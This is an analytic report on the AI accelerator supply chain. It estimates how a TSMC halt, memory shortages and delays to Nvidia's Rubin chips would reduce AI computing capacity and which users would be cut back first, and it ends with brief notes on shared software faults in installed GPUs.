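A labor dispute at Samsung in April and May 2026 is harder to use as a test. Workers held a one-day action that reportedly reduced output, and then planned an 18-day strike. Early reports disagreed about whether the strike took place, so the dispute isn't evidence that the supply chain withstood one. The one-day action is a poor guide to a longer stoppage because fabs are highly automated and can run for a while with few staff, but their machines eventually stop without maintenance.

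### Is the chain sturdy, or has it been lucky?

The case that the supply chain is resilient rests mainly on the helium shortage. For months, chipmakers lost a large source of helium, which they couldn't replace with another material and could barely store. A map of the supply chain drawn in February 2026 would have correctly shown South Korea's dependence on Qatar and marked it as a serious danger. But it wouldn't have shown how quickly buyers could change suppliers, or how much of the helium was going to users who couldn't pay as much as chipmakers.

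Those advantages would be much weaker if the lost supplier were TSMC. AI companies already use most of its packaging capacity, so they would have few poorer customers to outbid. Chipmakers can capture and reuse helium, but recycling can't make up for lost packaging capacity. A new leading-edge fab also takes years to build, whereas the United States could send more helium to Asia within months. The helium shock is therefore good evidence that the chain can survive the loss of a widely traded material, but very weak evidence about whether it could survive the loss of a fab.

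The earthquakes hit fabs, but none stopped TSMC's production for more than about ten days. This record doesn't rule out a substantial risk of a halt lasting several months. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, a common statistical rule gives about 3/*n* as the upper limit on its annual probability, at 95% confidence. TSMC has gone 27 years since the 1999 earthquake without such a halt, so by this rule the yearly risk could still be as high as 11%. The rule assumes that the risk stays constant, and the true figure is probably much lower, but 27 years are too few to show that a long halt is very unlikely. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC warns investors that it could lose important customers if a disruption is prolonged.

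### A blockade or war over Taiwan

The largest shock that analysts have tried to estimate is a conflict over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output, and that a blockade without a war would cost about 5%. In 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or a military response. It estimated that companies that depend on Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue.

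These totals differ widely, partly because they count different things. Bloomberg's war scenario includes damage to trade and financial markets as well as the loss of chips, while Rhodium deliberately left out some of the worst consequences. Neither is a forecast of accelerator supply. Both predate much of the growth in AI spending, so they probably understate how much now depends on TSMC.

A blockade of Taiwan could stop its fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports natural gas and helium by sea, and about a third of its gas came from Qatar before the Iran war. In March 2026 its government had to arrange cargoes from elsewhere, which it could do because the ports were open. If they were closed, power cuts could halt chip production, as they did after the 1999 earthquake, and finished chips might be impossible to export. Engineers restored Hsinchu's electricity within five days of that earthquake,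 but a shortage caused by a blockade would last until governments ended the blockade.

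## How soon would AI services feel a halt in chip production?

If TSMC's fabs stopped, installed accelerators would keep working, so the halt would at first only keep AI services from adding capacity. Users would notice it only when demand had outgrown the existing chips, probably months later. Toyota, by contrast, closed its assembly lines within days in 1997 when it ran short of a valve that every new car needs.

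### From the fab to a working service

Part of the delay comes from chips that have left the fab but are not yet in use. By Epoch AI's timings, these chips would keep shipments going for about 16 weeks after wafer production stopped, or 8 weeks after packaging stopped. Wafers spend roughly three months in the fab, and those still inside add to this reserve only if an early step fails and the later machines can still finish them, not if the whole fab stops.

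Server makers then build the accelerators into racks, and data-centre operators install them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that it began earning money from hardware about three months after receiving it. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The time from sale to use can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before they reach a data centre.

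Many AI chips have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that suppliers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million of these were running, and if it took two quarters, about 12 million were. Installing the rest could have increased working capacity by 25% to 67% without another sale.

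The table adds these delays together. It treats CoreWeave's "within weeks" as four weeks.

| Where production stops | Last accelerators ship after | Capacity stops growing after, with 4 weeks to install | With 3 months | With 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | 16 weeks | 20 weeks | 29 weeks | 42 weeks |
| Advanced packaging | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 21 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Shipping of finished accelerators | at once | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |

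These are averages for the whole industry. A company that was due to receive most of its chips next quarter would feel a halt sooner than one with racks waiting for electricity. Stocks held by server makers could delay the effect by a few weeks, but there is no good public figure for them.

### A worked example

Four quantities determine how much computing power is available. If *C*(*t*) is capacity at the start of month *t*, then

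*C*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*t*) + *A*(*t*) − *F*(*t*) − *R*(*t*),

where *A* is the capacity that arrives during the month, *F* is what fails and *R* is what owners retire. A halt at a fab eventually reduces *A* to zero but leaves *C* where it was.

Suppose capacity and demand both start at 100. Capacity normally grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 11% a month, and demand grows tenfold a year. A fab that all accelerators depend on then stops for six months, with three months of chips already in the pipeline. Based on the table above, three months is about right for a packaging halt with quick installation, but short for a halt at a fab. For now, suppose also that no chips fail or are retired.

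| Months after the fab stops | Capacity without a halt | Capacity with a halt | Demand served without a halt | Demand served with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 136 | 136 | 76% | 76% |
| 6 | 184 | 136 | 58% | 43% |
| 9 | 250 | 136 | 45% | 24% |
| 12 | 340 | 184–225 | 34% | 18–23% |

Chips take three months to get from the fab to data centres, so nobody outside the supply chain notices a six-month halt for the first three months. Deliveries then stop until month nine, three months after the fab restarts. The shortfall is largest at that point, with capacity 46% below what it would have been without the halt, so an operator who assessed the damage when the fab restarted would underestimate it.

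Even without a halt in chip production, the share of demand served would fall by 42 percentage points by month six. A halt would lower it by another 15 points.

How well capacity recovers depends on whether TSMC and its suppliers kept building new lines during the halt. If they did, the fab could restart at the output it had planned for that date. The industry would then be short only of the chips it failed to make, worth 115 units in this example, and after two years capacity would be 90% of what it would have been without the halt. If expansion also stopped, and output had to grow again from its old level, the whole industry would stay six months behind. Its capacity would remain at 54% of the original path for as long as growth continued at the same rate. These two cases give the range in the last row of the table.

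The size of the pipeline affects when the shortage begins, but not how deep it becomes relative to the path without a halt. If capacity grows *g*-fold a year and the halt lasts *h* months, capacity at the worst point is

*g*^(−*h*/12)

of what it would have been.

| Length of halt | Growth of 2.6-fold a year | 3.4-fold | 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| 3 months | 79% | 74% | 68% |
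| 6 months | 62% | 54% | 47% |
| 12 months | 38% | 29% | 22% |

Earthquakes have so far stopped production at TSMC for about ten days or less at a time, and a halt of that length would cause a loss of only a few percent. A halt does more damage when growth is faster, because the industry loses more chips each month.

### How fast is capacity growing?

The 3.4-fold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026). The study estimated how many tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) Nvidia's newest chips could produce. It assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

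A model answers in two stages. It first reads the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer token by token, and for each one the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and their notes on the conversation from memory. Operators can overlap the stages for different users, so the slower of the two resources sets the pace. For a request of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, a rack of 72 GPUs serving *B* users at once needs

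max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds,

where the first term is arithmetic and the second is moving data. This is an ideal figure, before any losses. Up to about 870 users, adding more people makes better use of the rack. Going from 435 users to 870 slows each of them by about 17% but raises total output by two-thirds. An operator short of chips could use that trade to get more from a rack that wasn't full, though busy services have probably made it already.

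Epoch AI used a model calibrated against 111 real test runs to estimate output at 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000. AI agents working through large amounts of code typically make long requests. If users move from short questions to long agent sessions, the same chips can serve far fewer requests, even if nothing in the supply chain fails.

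In the study, arithmetic capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and memory speed 4.1-fold. Over time the slower of the two limits total capacity, so the total also grows 3.4-fold a year. In newer measurements, raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year, but Li found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, because new chips have improved more at this work than their peak arithmetic speed suggests.

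Growth may also be slowing. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing power that suppliers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Given this uncertainty, a range of 2.6- to 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity is more appropriate than any single number. At those rates, a six-month halt would leave capacity at 47% to 62% of its expected level.

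### How fast is demand growing?

Demand is harder to measure. Google's token traffic grew about tenfold in a year. The newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers grew by about as much and is now about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Depending on where in that range demand fell, there could be plenty of spare capacity or a severe shortage.

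The tenfold figure probably exaggerates the problem. It counts tokens that companies served, so they had enough chips to serve them. If the capacity to run a model of fixed size grew only 3.4-fold, the remaining growth, about threefold, must have come from smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle or doing other work. Some of those gains would continue during a halt, since engineers can improve software without new chips.

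Here is the share of demand served in the same example, with different assumptions about demand:

| Growth of demand | Month 6, no halt | Month 6, halt | Month 9, no halt | Month 9, halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold a year | 100% | 74% | 100% | 54% |
| 5-fold | 82% | 61% | 75% | 41% |
| 10-fold | 58% | 43% | 45% | 24% |

If software gains covered the difference between 10 and 3.4, the first row would apply. To also cancel the effect of the halt, engineers would have to get 36% more work out of each chip by month six and 84% more by month nine, on top of their usual progress. In the calibration, a GB200 rack that could in theory produce 640,000 tokens a second produced an estimated 400,000, so even perfect software of the current kind would add only 60%. Smaller models that do the same work could add more.

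The timing of a shortage also depends on how much spare capacity there is when the fab stops. The example assumes that all chips are fully used on that day. If demand were instead half of capacity and grew tenfold a year, it would overtake supply after about 7.7 months without a halt and 5.2 months with one. The halt would therefore bring the shortage forward by two and a half months.

"Demand" here means what people would use at today's prices. In a shortage, prices would rise, some users would switch to smaller models, and others would use less, so these percentages are not forecasts of how many requests would go unanswered.

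### How quickly do installed chips wear out?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the best-known figures on failures. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, there were 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At that rate, the number of GPU and memory faults in a year would equal about 9% of the number of chips.

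The 9% annual rate counts faults, and many faulty GPUs work again after a restart or a repair. Despite the interruptions, the cluster spent over 90% of the time on useful training. But the chips were fairly new, and 54 days of data can't show how they behave in their fifth year. Comparable public figures for Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are scarce. The same failure rate could cause more trouble with these chips, because a GB200 rack links 72 GPUs into one machine. At 9% a year, a rack would have a fault about every eight weeks.

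Even if every one of these faults were permanent, failures would cause only a small part of the capacity shortfall from a six-month halt. In the example, capacity would fall from 136 to about 130 units during the six months without arrivals, while the halt would prevent 115 units of growth. If the world never made another accelerator, a constant loss of 9% a year would take more than seven years to halve the installed base. Operators could slow the decline by reusing working parts from broken racks.

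Retirements matter even less, because owners decide when to retire their chips. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts and keeps them for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI records 2022 sales equal to about 280,000 H100s, or about 1.4% of the total sold by the end of 2025, though its data for 2022 are incomplete. Scrapping all of those chips would hardly reduce the total, and operators would have good reason to keep them in a shortage.

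### When the fab runs but the chips are faulty

A fab can also run normally and produce too few working chips. If the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, falls from 80% to 40%, the fab's output of working chips halves.

Nvidia had this problem with Blackwell, which it announced in March 2024. In August the press reported that a design flaw would delay the chips by about three months. Later that month Nvidia confirmed that it had changed a mask, one of the stencils that scanners use to print a chip's layers, to improve the yield. In October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chips had worked but the yield had been low, and that the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault". TSMC helped Nvidia fix the flaw.

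The supply of AI computing kept growing because Nvidia went on selling Hopper, its previous generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the main Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, rose from about 650,000 in the second quarter of 2024 to 790,000 in the third. The margins of error overlap, so the increase is likely but not certain. In the fourth quarter Nvidia sold about 680,000 of them, along with its first 200,000 or so Blackwell B200s. Its data-centre revenue rose in every quarter of that year. Customers who had planned around Blackwell could still buy the less efficient Hopper chips or wait.

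This was a fairly lucky case. Engineers found the flaw before Nvidia had shipped many chips, and both generations used closely related TSMC processes, so the old product was still in full production. A similar flaw in Rubin might be harder to work around. TSMC can't simply make the older Blackwell design on Rubin's 3-nanometre lines, and Rubin also uses a newer type of HBM. To fall back on Blackwell, Nvidia would need enough capacity on the older lines and enough of the older memory.

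If the faulty design accounted for 60% of new computing power and there were no fallback, a six-month delay would leave capacity at about 182 in month nine, using the other figures from the example. Capacity would be 250 without the flaw and 136 with a complete halt. A fault in TSMC's 3-nanometre process itself would have an effect closer to that of a complete halt, since AMD and Google also use that process.

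By contrast, a flaw that appeared only after chips were installed would reduce *C* immediately, with no pipeline to delay the damage. GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a defect forced operators to run them at three-quarters of their speed, total capacity would fall by 10%. No such defect has affected a whole generation of accelerators, but existing services would feel this kind of hardware failure first.

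### Training, new models and existing services

Companies use accelerators both to train models and to run them, and in a shortage training is easier to delay. A developer with half the chips it expected can let a training run take about twice as long, or train a smaller model. Customers expect immediate answers, so a service needs enough chips for its busiest hour.

A developer might divide its 100 units of computing equally between services and research (including training), with each normally growing 3.4-fold a year. At month six of the example, it wants 92 units for each but has only 136 in total. If it protects its services, research gets 44, less than it had at the start. By month nine, services need 125 units, which leaves 11 for research. Up to this point, customers would have noticed only that promised new models were late.

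Real companies might choose differently. A developer that stopped training for months could fall behind rivals, so it might let its services get slower or more expensive instead. Research also increasingly relies on running models, so cutting back on running them would slow research too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

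The largest developers could keep adding computing power for a while by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems and smaller companies' models, among other things. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. If the world's stock stopped growing for six months, two companies that together used 20% of it would need 40% to keep up that pace.

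AI companies that needed more computing capacity during a halt would have to outbid other users, and there are signs that this is already happening. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thought the most likely cause was heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. During a halt, extra money couldn't bring in more chips within months, so one company could gain capacity only if another lost it. A small firm that rents accelerators by the hour could lose its service even if the world's total capacity stayed the same.

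A halt would also make new models harder to serve. A larger model usually needs more computing per token, so a fixed number of chips can serve fewer people. If a model needs twice as much computing per token, the same chips can produce only half as many tokens. Developers might finish training such a model during a halt and still hold it back, or offer it only to customers who pay the most. Researchers could still improve models on a fixed stock of chips. But the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, and to keep that up for six months without new chips, a developer would have to give its largest run more than twice the share of its computing that it had planned.

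## What does a memory shortage do to AI services, and who is cut back first?

A long halt at TSMC is still hypothetical, but a memory shortage began in the second half of 2025 and was still getting worse in late 2026. It limits how many new accelerators companies can finish and has led Nvidia to plan some with less memory than it first intended. The shortage has probably affected AI users somewhat, but so far it has most clearly hurt people buying phones and computers.

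### Why memory sets the pace of an answer

To write each token of an answer, an accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In Epoch AI's example, the model has a trillion weights and each takes up half a byte, so the chips must read 500 GB. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs can read 576 TB a second, so one step takes

500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds.

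With a quarter less bandwidth, the same step takes about 1.16 milliseconds, a third longer. Faster arithmetic wouldn't help, because the processors would still be waiting for data.

Operators spread this cost by batching, which means serving many users at once. After reading the weights once, the rack can write one token for every user in the batch. It also has to read its notes on each user's conversation, about 0.28 GB for a request of 8,000 tokens. With *B* users and a bandwidth of *M* gigabytes per millisecond, a step takes

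(500 + 0.28*B*) / *M* milliseconds.

| Users at once | Data read per token | Time per step | With a quarter less bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 GB | 0.87 ms | 1.16 ms |
| 100 | 5.3 GB | 0.92 ms | 1.22 ms |
| 435 | 1.4 GB | 1.08 ms | 1.44 ms |
| 870 | 0.9 GB | 1.29 ms | 1.72 ms |

Increasing the number of users on the rack from one to 870 makes each wait about 50% longer per token, but the rack produces nearly 600 times as many tokens. With a quarter less memory bandwidth, arithmetic would become the limit at about 1,390 users instead of about 870. An operator could then keep the rack's total output unchanged by serving 60% more people at once, but each would get tokens 37% more slowly.

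Batching saves less memory bandwidth on long requests, because users share the model's weights but each needs a separate KV cache, which stores the model's working data for that user's text. At 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 4 GB per user, so the caches for 120 users are as large as the whole model. Coding agents make long requests, so they need the most bandwidth.

Real racks are slower than these figures imply. Epoch AI estimated from test runs that they achieve only about 30% of the stated bandwidth and lose another 5 milliseconds per token to other delays. A single user would then wait about 7.9 milliseconds per token. With a quarter less bandwidth, the wait would be about 8.9 milliseconds, or 12% longer, which is a smaller slowdown than the simple calculation gives.

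### How HBM takes memory from other products

Memory makers must divide their wafers between HBM and the ordinary DRAM used in phones, computers and servers. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2026 HBM will take 22% of the three big makers' DRAM wafers but provide only 9% of their bits. On those figures, an HBM wafer yields about 35% as many bits as an ordinary one, partly because HBM dies are larger and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces nearly three gigabytes of other DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM's share of wafers to reach 30% by the end of 2027. If the total number of wafers didn't grow, other DRAM would get about 10% fewer wafers than a year earlier.

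Buyers have bid up the price of the remaining memory. A 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the usual memory in new computers, cost $8.70 under contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to figures from the Taiwanese memory company Team Group reported in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight such chips, so their cost rose from about $70 to $384.

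HBM prices rose more slowly than ordinary memory prices because makers and buyers set them once a year. TrendForce estimates that ordinary server memory has earned makers more per wafer than HBM since the first quarter of 2026. Makers could therefore threaten to move wafers back to ordinary memory unless AI companies paid more for HBM. Negotiations over 2027 prices had stalled by June, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026), which forecast steep increases.

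Large buyers have tried to secure supply years ahead. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies have even accepted minimum prices in such agreements. Smaller buyers can't count on their contracts. Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, said that his company "can't get enough volume" under its contracts and has to buy on the spot market, where prices are 30–50% higher.

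SK Hynix warns that the shortage could last through 2030. Chen doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that the industry could end up with too much capacity.

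SK Hynix has a financial interest in forecasting a long shortage. Its operating profit was 80% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and customers who expect years of scarcity are more willing to sign long contracts. Investors seem less convinced that the boom will last. In late October the company's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow. A shortage through 2027 looks likely, but the forecasts for later years depend on how much AI companies keep spending.

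### Nvidia's chips with less memory

TrendForce expects the supply of HBM, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% in 2027. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. To keep up that pace, chip designers would have to use nearly 40% less HBM for each unit of computing power.

In October 2026, Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth listed on the data sheet for its new Rubin GPU from 22 to 19.2 TB a second without announcing the change, according to 이 (2026), in *엔비디아, 베라 루빈 HBM4 대역폭 13% 하향…삼성·SK하이닉스 공급 확대 기대*. People in the industry inferred that Nvidia wanted to accept slower HBM4, which memory makers can produce more reliably, instead of waiting for enough of the fastest.

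The change lowers the bandwidth of a 72-GPU rack from 1,580 to 1,400 TB a second, so reading Epoch AI's 500 GB model would take 0.36 milliseconds instead of 0.32. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports a larger percentage cut for the smaller eight-GPU system, from 176 to 130 TB a second, or 26%, which would raise the reading time from 2.8 to 3.8 milliseconds. Rubin still has more than twice the bandwidth of Blackwell, so customers are losing only part of the improvement they had planned for.

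Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, may have less memory than Nvidia first planned. Nvidia tested at least three versions over the summer, partly because it might not get enough advanced HBM, according to three people who spoke to Liu and Liu (*Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea*). *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) reports that some samples had 192 or 256 GB, compared with 288 GB on the ordinary Rubin. Nvidia originally announced up to 1 TB, but for a larger package with four processor dies, so comparing the samples with that figure exaggerates the reduction.

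Nvidia's baseline was 12-layer stacks of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, but it was also considering eight-layer stacks and HBM4 itself, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). It had not decided by August. In October, Samsung and SK Hynix were aiming to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*).

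Memory stacks with fewer layers let Nvidia make more GPUs from the same supply of memory. If each GPU has eight stacks, 960,000 memory dies are enough for 10,000 GPUs with 12 layers per stack, or 15,000 with eight. A shorter stack has the same number of connections to the processor, so answers needn't be slower, but each GPU would have less room for large models and long conversations.

Even Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, can't buy all the ordinary memory it wants. In June it halved the memory for the central processors in its Rubin systems because suppliers had allocated it too little for 2027, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026). TrendForce estimated that the main suppliers could supply only about 60% of the memory of this type that Nvidia needed.

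### Was Vera Rubin late?

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's name for systems that combine its Rubin GPUs with its Vera central processors. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang rejected reports that manufacturing problems could delay them, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*. In November, reports resurfaced that large shipments would slip, this time to the first half of 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지*. The competing explanations were a shortage of HBM4 and a low yield of substrates, the boards under the packaged chips, for which the Korean company Doosan supplies material.

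A shortage of HBM4 would affect Nvidia and other chip designers that use it, while a substrate problem might affect only Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, in which case fixing one shortage would help only until the other part ran short.

On 29 November, EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reported that the investment bank Nomura had cut its 2026 estimate of Rubin units by 19%, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million. Nomura blamed low yields of HBM4 memory, limited packaging capacity at TSMC and the difficulty of cooling the new systems. It cut its 2026 estimate of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks by only 3%, to 60,000. Those racks would hold 4.3 million GPUs, so the figure must include Blackwell systems, which probably replaced many of the missing Rubins. Nomura also raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 racks to 75,000.

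Two days later, however, Nvidia's vice-president Ian Buck said that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, the fastest production increase in its history, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. So volume shipments had begun, though they may still have been delayed. At 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a month, Nvidia would need almost two years to ship 1.63 million GPUs. Nomura may be counting chips before they go into racks, and Nvidia's rate may be well above 1,000. Still, Rubin most likely reached customers in 2026 in smaller numbers than analysts had expected.

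### How scarcity reaches users

An AI company with too few chips can charge more, limit usage, answer more slowly, switch users to a smaller model, postpone a launch or turn customers away. Of these, only higher prices and published limits are easy for outsiders to see.

The scarcity has hardly affected consumer prices. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the main providers had mostly kept their subscription prices the same, although they had added expensive tiers, such as ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month beside the $20 Plus plan. Businesses have paid more for chips. Google designs its own accelerators, but in June 2026 it agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX until June 2029, in a deal that EconoTimes values at about $30 billion. That is roughly $270,000 per GPU, or $10 an hour, presumably including the building and electricity.

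AI companies have both tightened and loosened their usage limits. By May 2026 Anthropic had reduced users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. If demand is 100 units by day and 40 at night, moving 20 units to nighttime reduces the capacity needed from 100 to 80. In February 2026 OpenAI temporarily doubled paying customers' limits on its coding agent, Codex, when it launched a new Codex app. A company may tighten its limits to save chips or loosen them to win customers, so a change in limits is weak evidence of how many chips it has.

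Companies sometimes explain why they limit a service. When OpenAI limited image generation in March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "our GPUs are melting", and free users had to wait longer for the feature. Epoch AI inferred a wider shortage of computing from Anthropic's quotas and the growth in demand. That inference is reasonable, but the shortage may not be one of memory. Counterpoint Research expects memory bandwidth, packaging, networking and electricity all to limit supply.

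Slower answers are harder to interpret. In Epoch AI's spot checks, GPT-5.5 produced about 30–35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 about 40–45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 50–60, but these speeds varied a lot over time. A service may slow down because the operator has put more users on each rack, or because people are sending longer requests. Users may also fail to notice when a company sends an easy question to a smaller model.

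Large customers can be cut back too. Google reportedly limited Meta's use of its Gemini models in 2026. Meta could have afforded to pay more, so if the report is right, access didn't depend on price alone. Google most likely needed the same chips for its own services and other customers. Carmakers faced similar rationing in 2021.

Even when the world as a whole has enough chips, a company can run short at its busiest hour and ration its service while chips elsewhere do less valuable work. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could alone have served every token then in use, as long as requests were short or of medium length. But AI companies use many of their chips for research, and the largest developers own or rent only part of the total. Their best models may also need more computing than the trillion-parameter model in the estimate.

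### Who is cut back first?

Buyers of phones and computers have been hurt first, because memory makers earn more by selling to data centres. Herbst reports that the research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. Apple raised the starting prices of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100 and then reportedly cut its orders for parts. Some computers now come with less memory at the same price. Carmakers are also competing with AI companies for DRAM, as are makers of the networking equipment that data centres need to connect their accelerators.

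Free users are the easiest to cut back. They have no contract and pay nothing directly, though some bring in advertising revenue or later become subscribers. A company that needs to save chips can lower their limits or give them a smaller model without losing much income. Subscribers on cheap plans probably come next. Large business customers can negotiate guaranteed capacity, and breaking that guarantee could be very expensive for the provider.

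A memory shortage affects small firms and researchers mainly through the rental market. After rental prices rose 30% in early 2026, a laboratory with a fixed grant could rent chips for 23% fewer hours. Nomura expects SpaceX and its AI company xAI, along with companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to buy perhaps 55–60% of Nvidia's racks in 2027. Some of those chips will be available to smaller customers, but a large developer can reserve them for years, as Google did.

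People in poorer countries are more likely to depend on free services, and even a cheap subscription takes a larger share of their income. Higher phone prices also make the services harder to reach. Export policy can also cause shortages in these countries. EconoTimes reported that in November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries because of American export policy.

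Paying customers can use far more than an equal share of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 6 billion tokens a second for requests of 25,000 tokens, or about 1.9 million tokens a month for each person on Earth. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 25 million tokens from the same model. One engineer could therefore use about 13 people's monthly shares in a day. That work may well be worth the price, but in a shortage the market will tend to provide computing for it before a student's homework question.

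### Can better software make up the difference?

Epoch AI argues that everyday users needn't lose access to good AI, because small models improve so quickly. Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model in its calculations, scored close to GPT-5's August 2025 level on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it cost $4 per million output tokens, compared with about $30 for GPT-5.5. Someone who switched from GPT-5.5 to Kimi would have gone back less than a year in capability, a small loss for many tasks.

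Software can also get more out of the same memory. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the predictions are right, the chips read the large model's weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of text generation at a given batch size and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Engineers can also store each weight in fewer bits, which reduces the time needed to read them. Reading the weights of Epoch AI's model takes 0.87 milliseconds, but would take 1.74 if each weight took up a full byte.

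But most large providers probably use speculative decoding already, so they can't gain the same improvement again in a shortage. Greater efficiency also makes new uses affordable, and those uses take up some of the freed capacity. The savings are smaller for long agent sessions, where each user's notes make up much of the data the chips must read.

The argument is strongest for people with ordinary questions, who can switch models in seconds and may not notice the difference. It is weaker for a company that has tested its software with one model, which would have to repeat those tests before switching. Phone buyers also gain little unless AI companies use the savings to buy less memory, and so far those companies have kept trying to buy more.

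## What could suddenly cut off a safety-critical user?

A chip shortage takes months to reach users, and even rationing usually leaves them with some service. A hospital, grid operator, bank or armed force also has to worry about losing a service within minutes. A government order could cut it off that quickly, as could a fault in the accelerators already in use or in the software, networks and electricity they depend on. AI services have had many abrupt outages, but no large one is publicly known to have been caused by accelerators failing together.

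### Faults that installed accelerators share

An accelerator needs firmware stored on the device to start it up, a driver to let the server's operating system control it, and compilers and libraries to turn a model into instructions it can carry out. Nvidia writes most of this software for its own chips, so rival AI companies with different models and data centres may run the same driver. If a new version of the driver crashed servers after a few days, every company that had installed it in the same week could lose capacity at about the same time.

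Security researchers found serious flaws in Nvidia's software in 2025. Cloud customers often share a GPU server, and Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects their separate programs to the GPUs. In July 2025 the security company Wiz reported that a malicious customer could use a flaw in the toolkit to take over the whole server. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments contained the vulnerable software. Nvidia had a fix ready, but earlier that year it had needed two attempts to repair a similar flaw. In August Wiz described flaws in Triton, Nvidia's software for running models, that could let an outsider without a password steal a model or change its answers.

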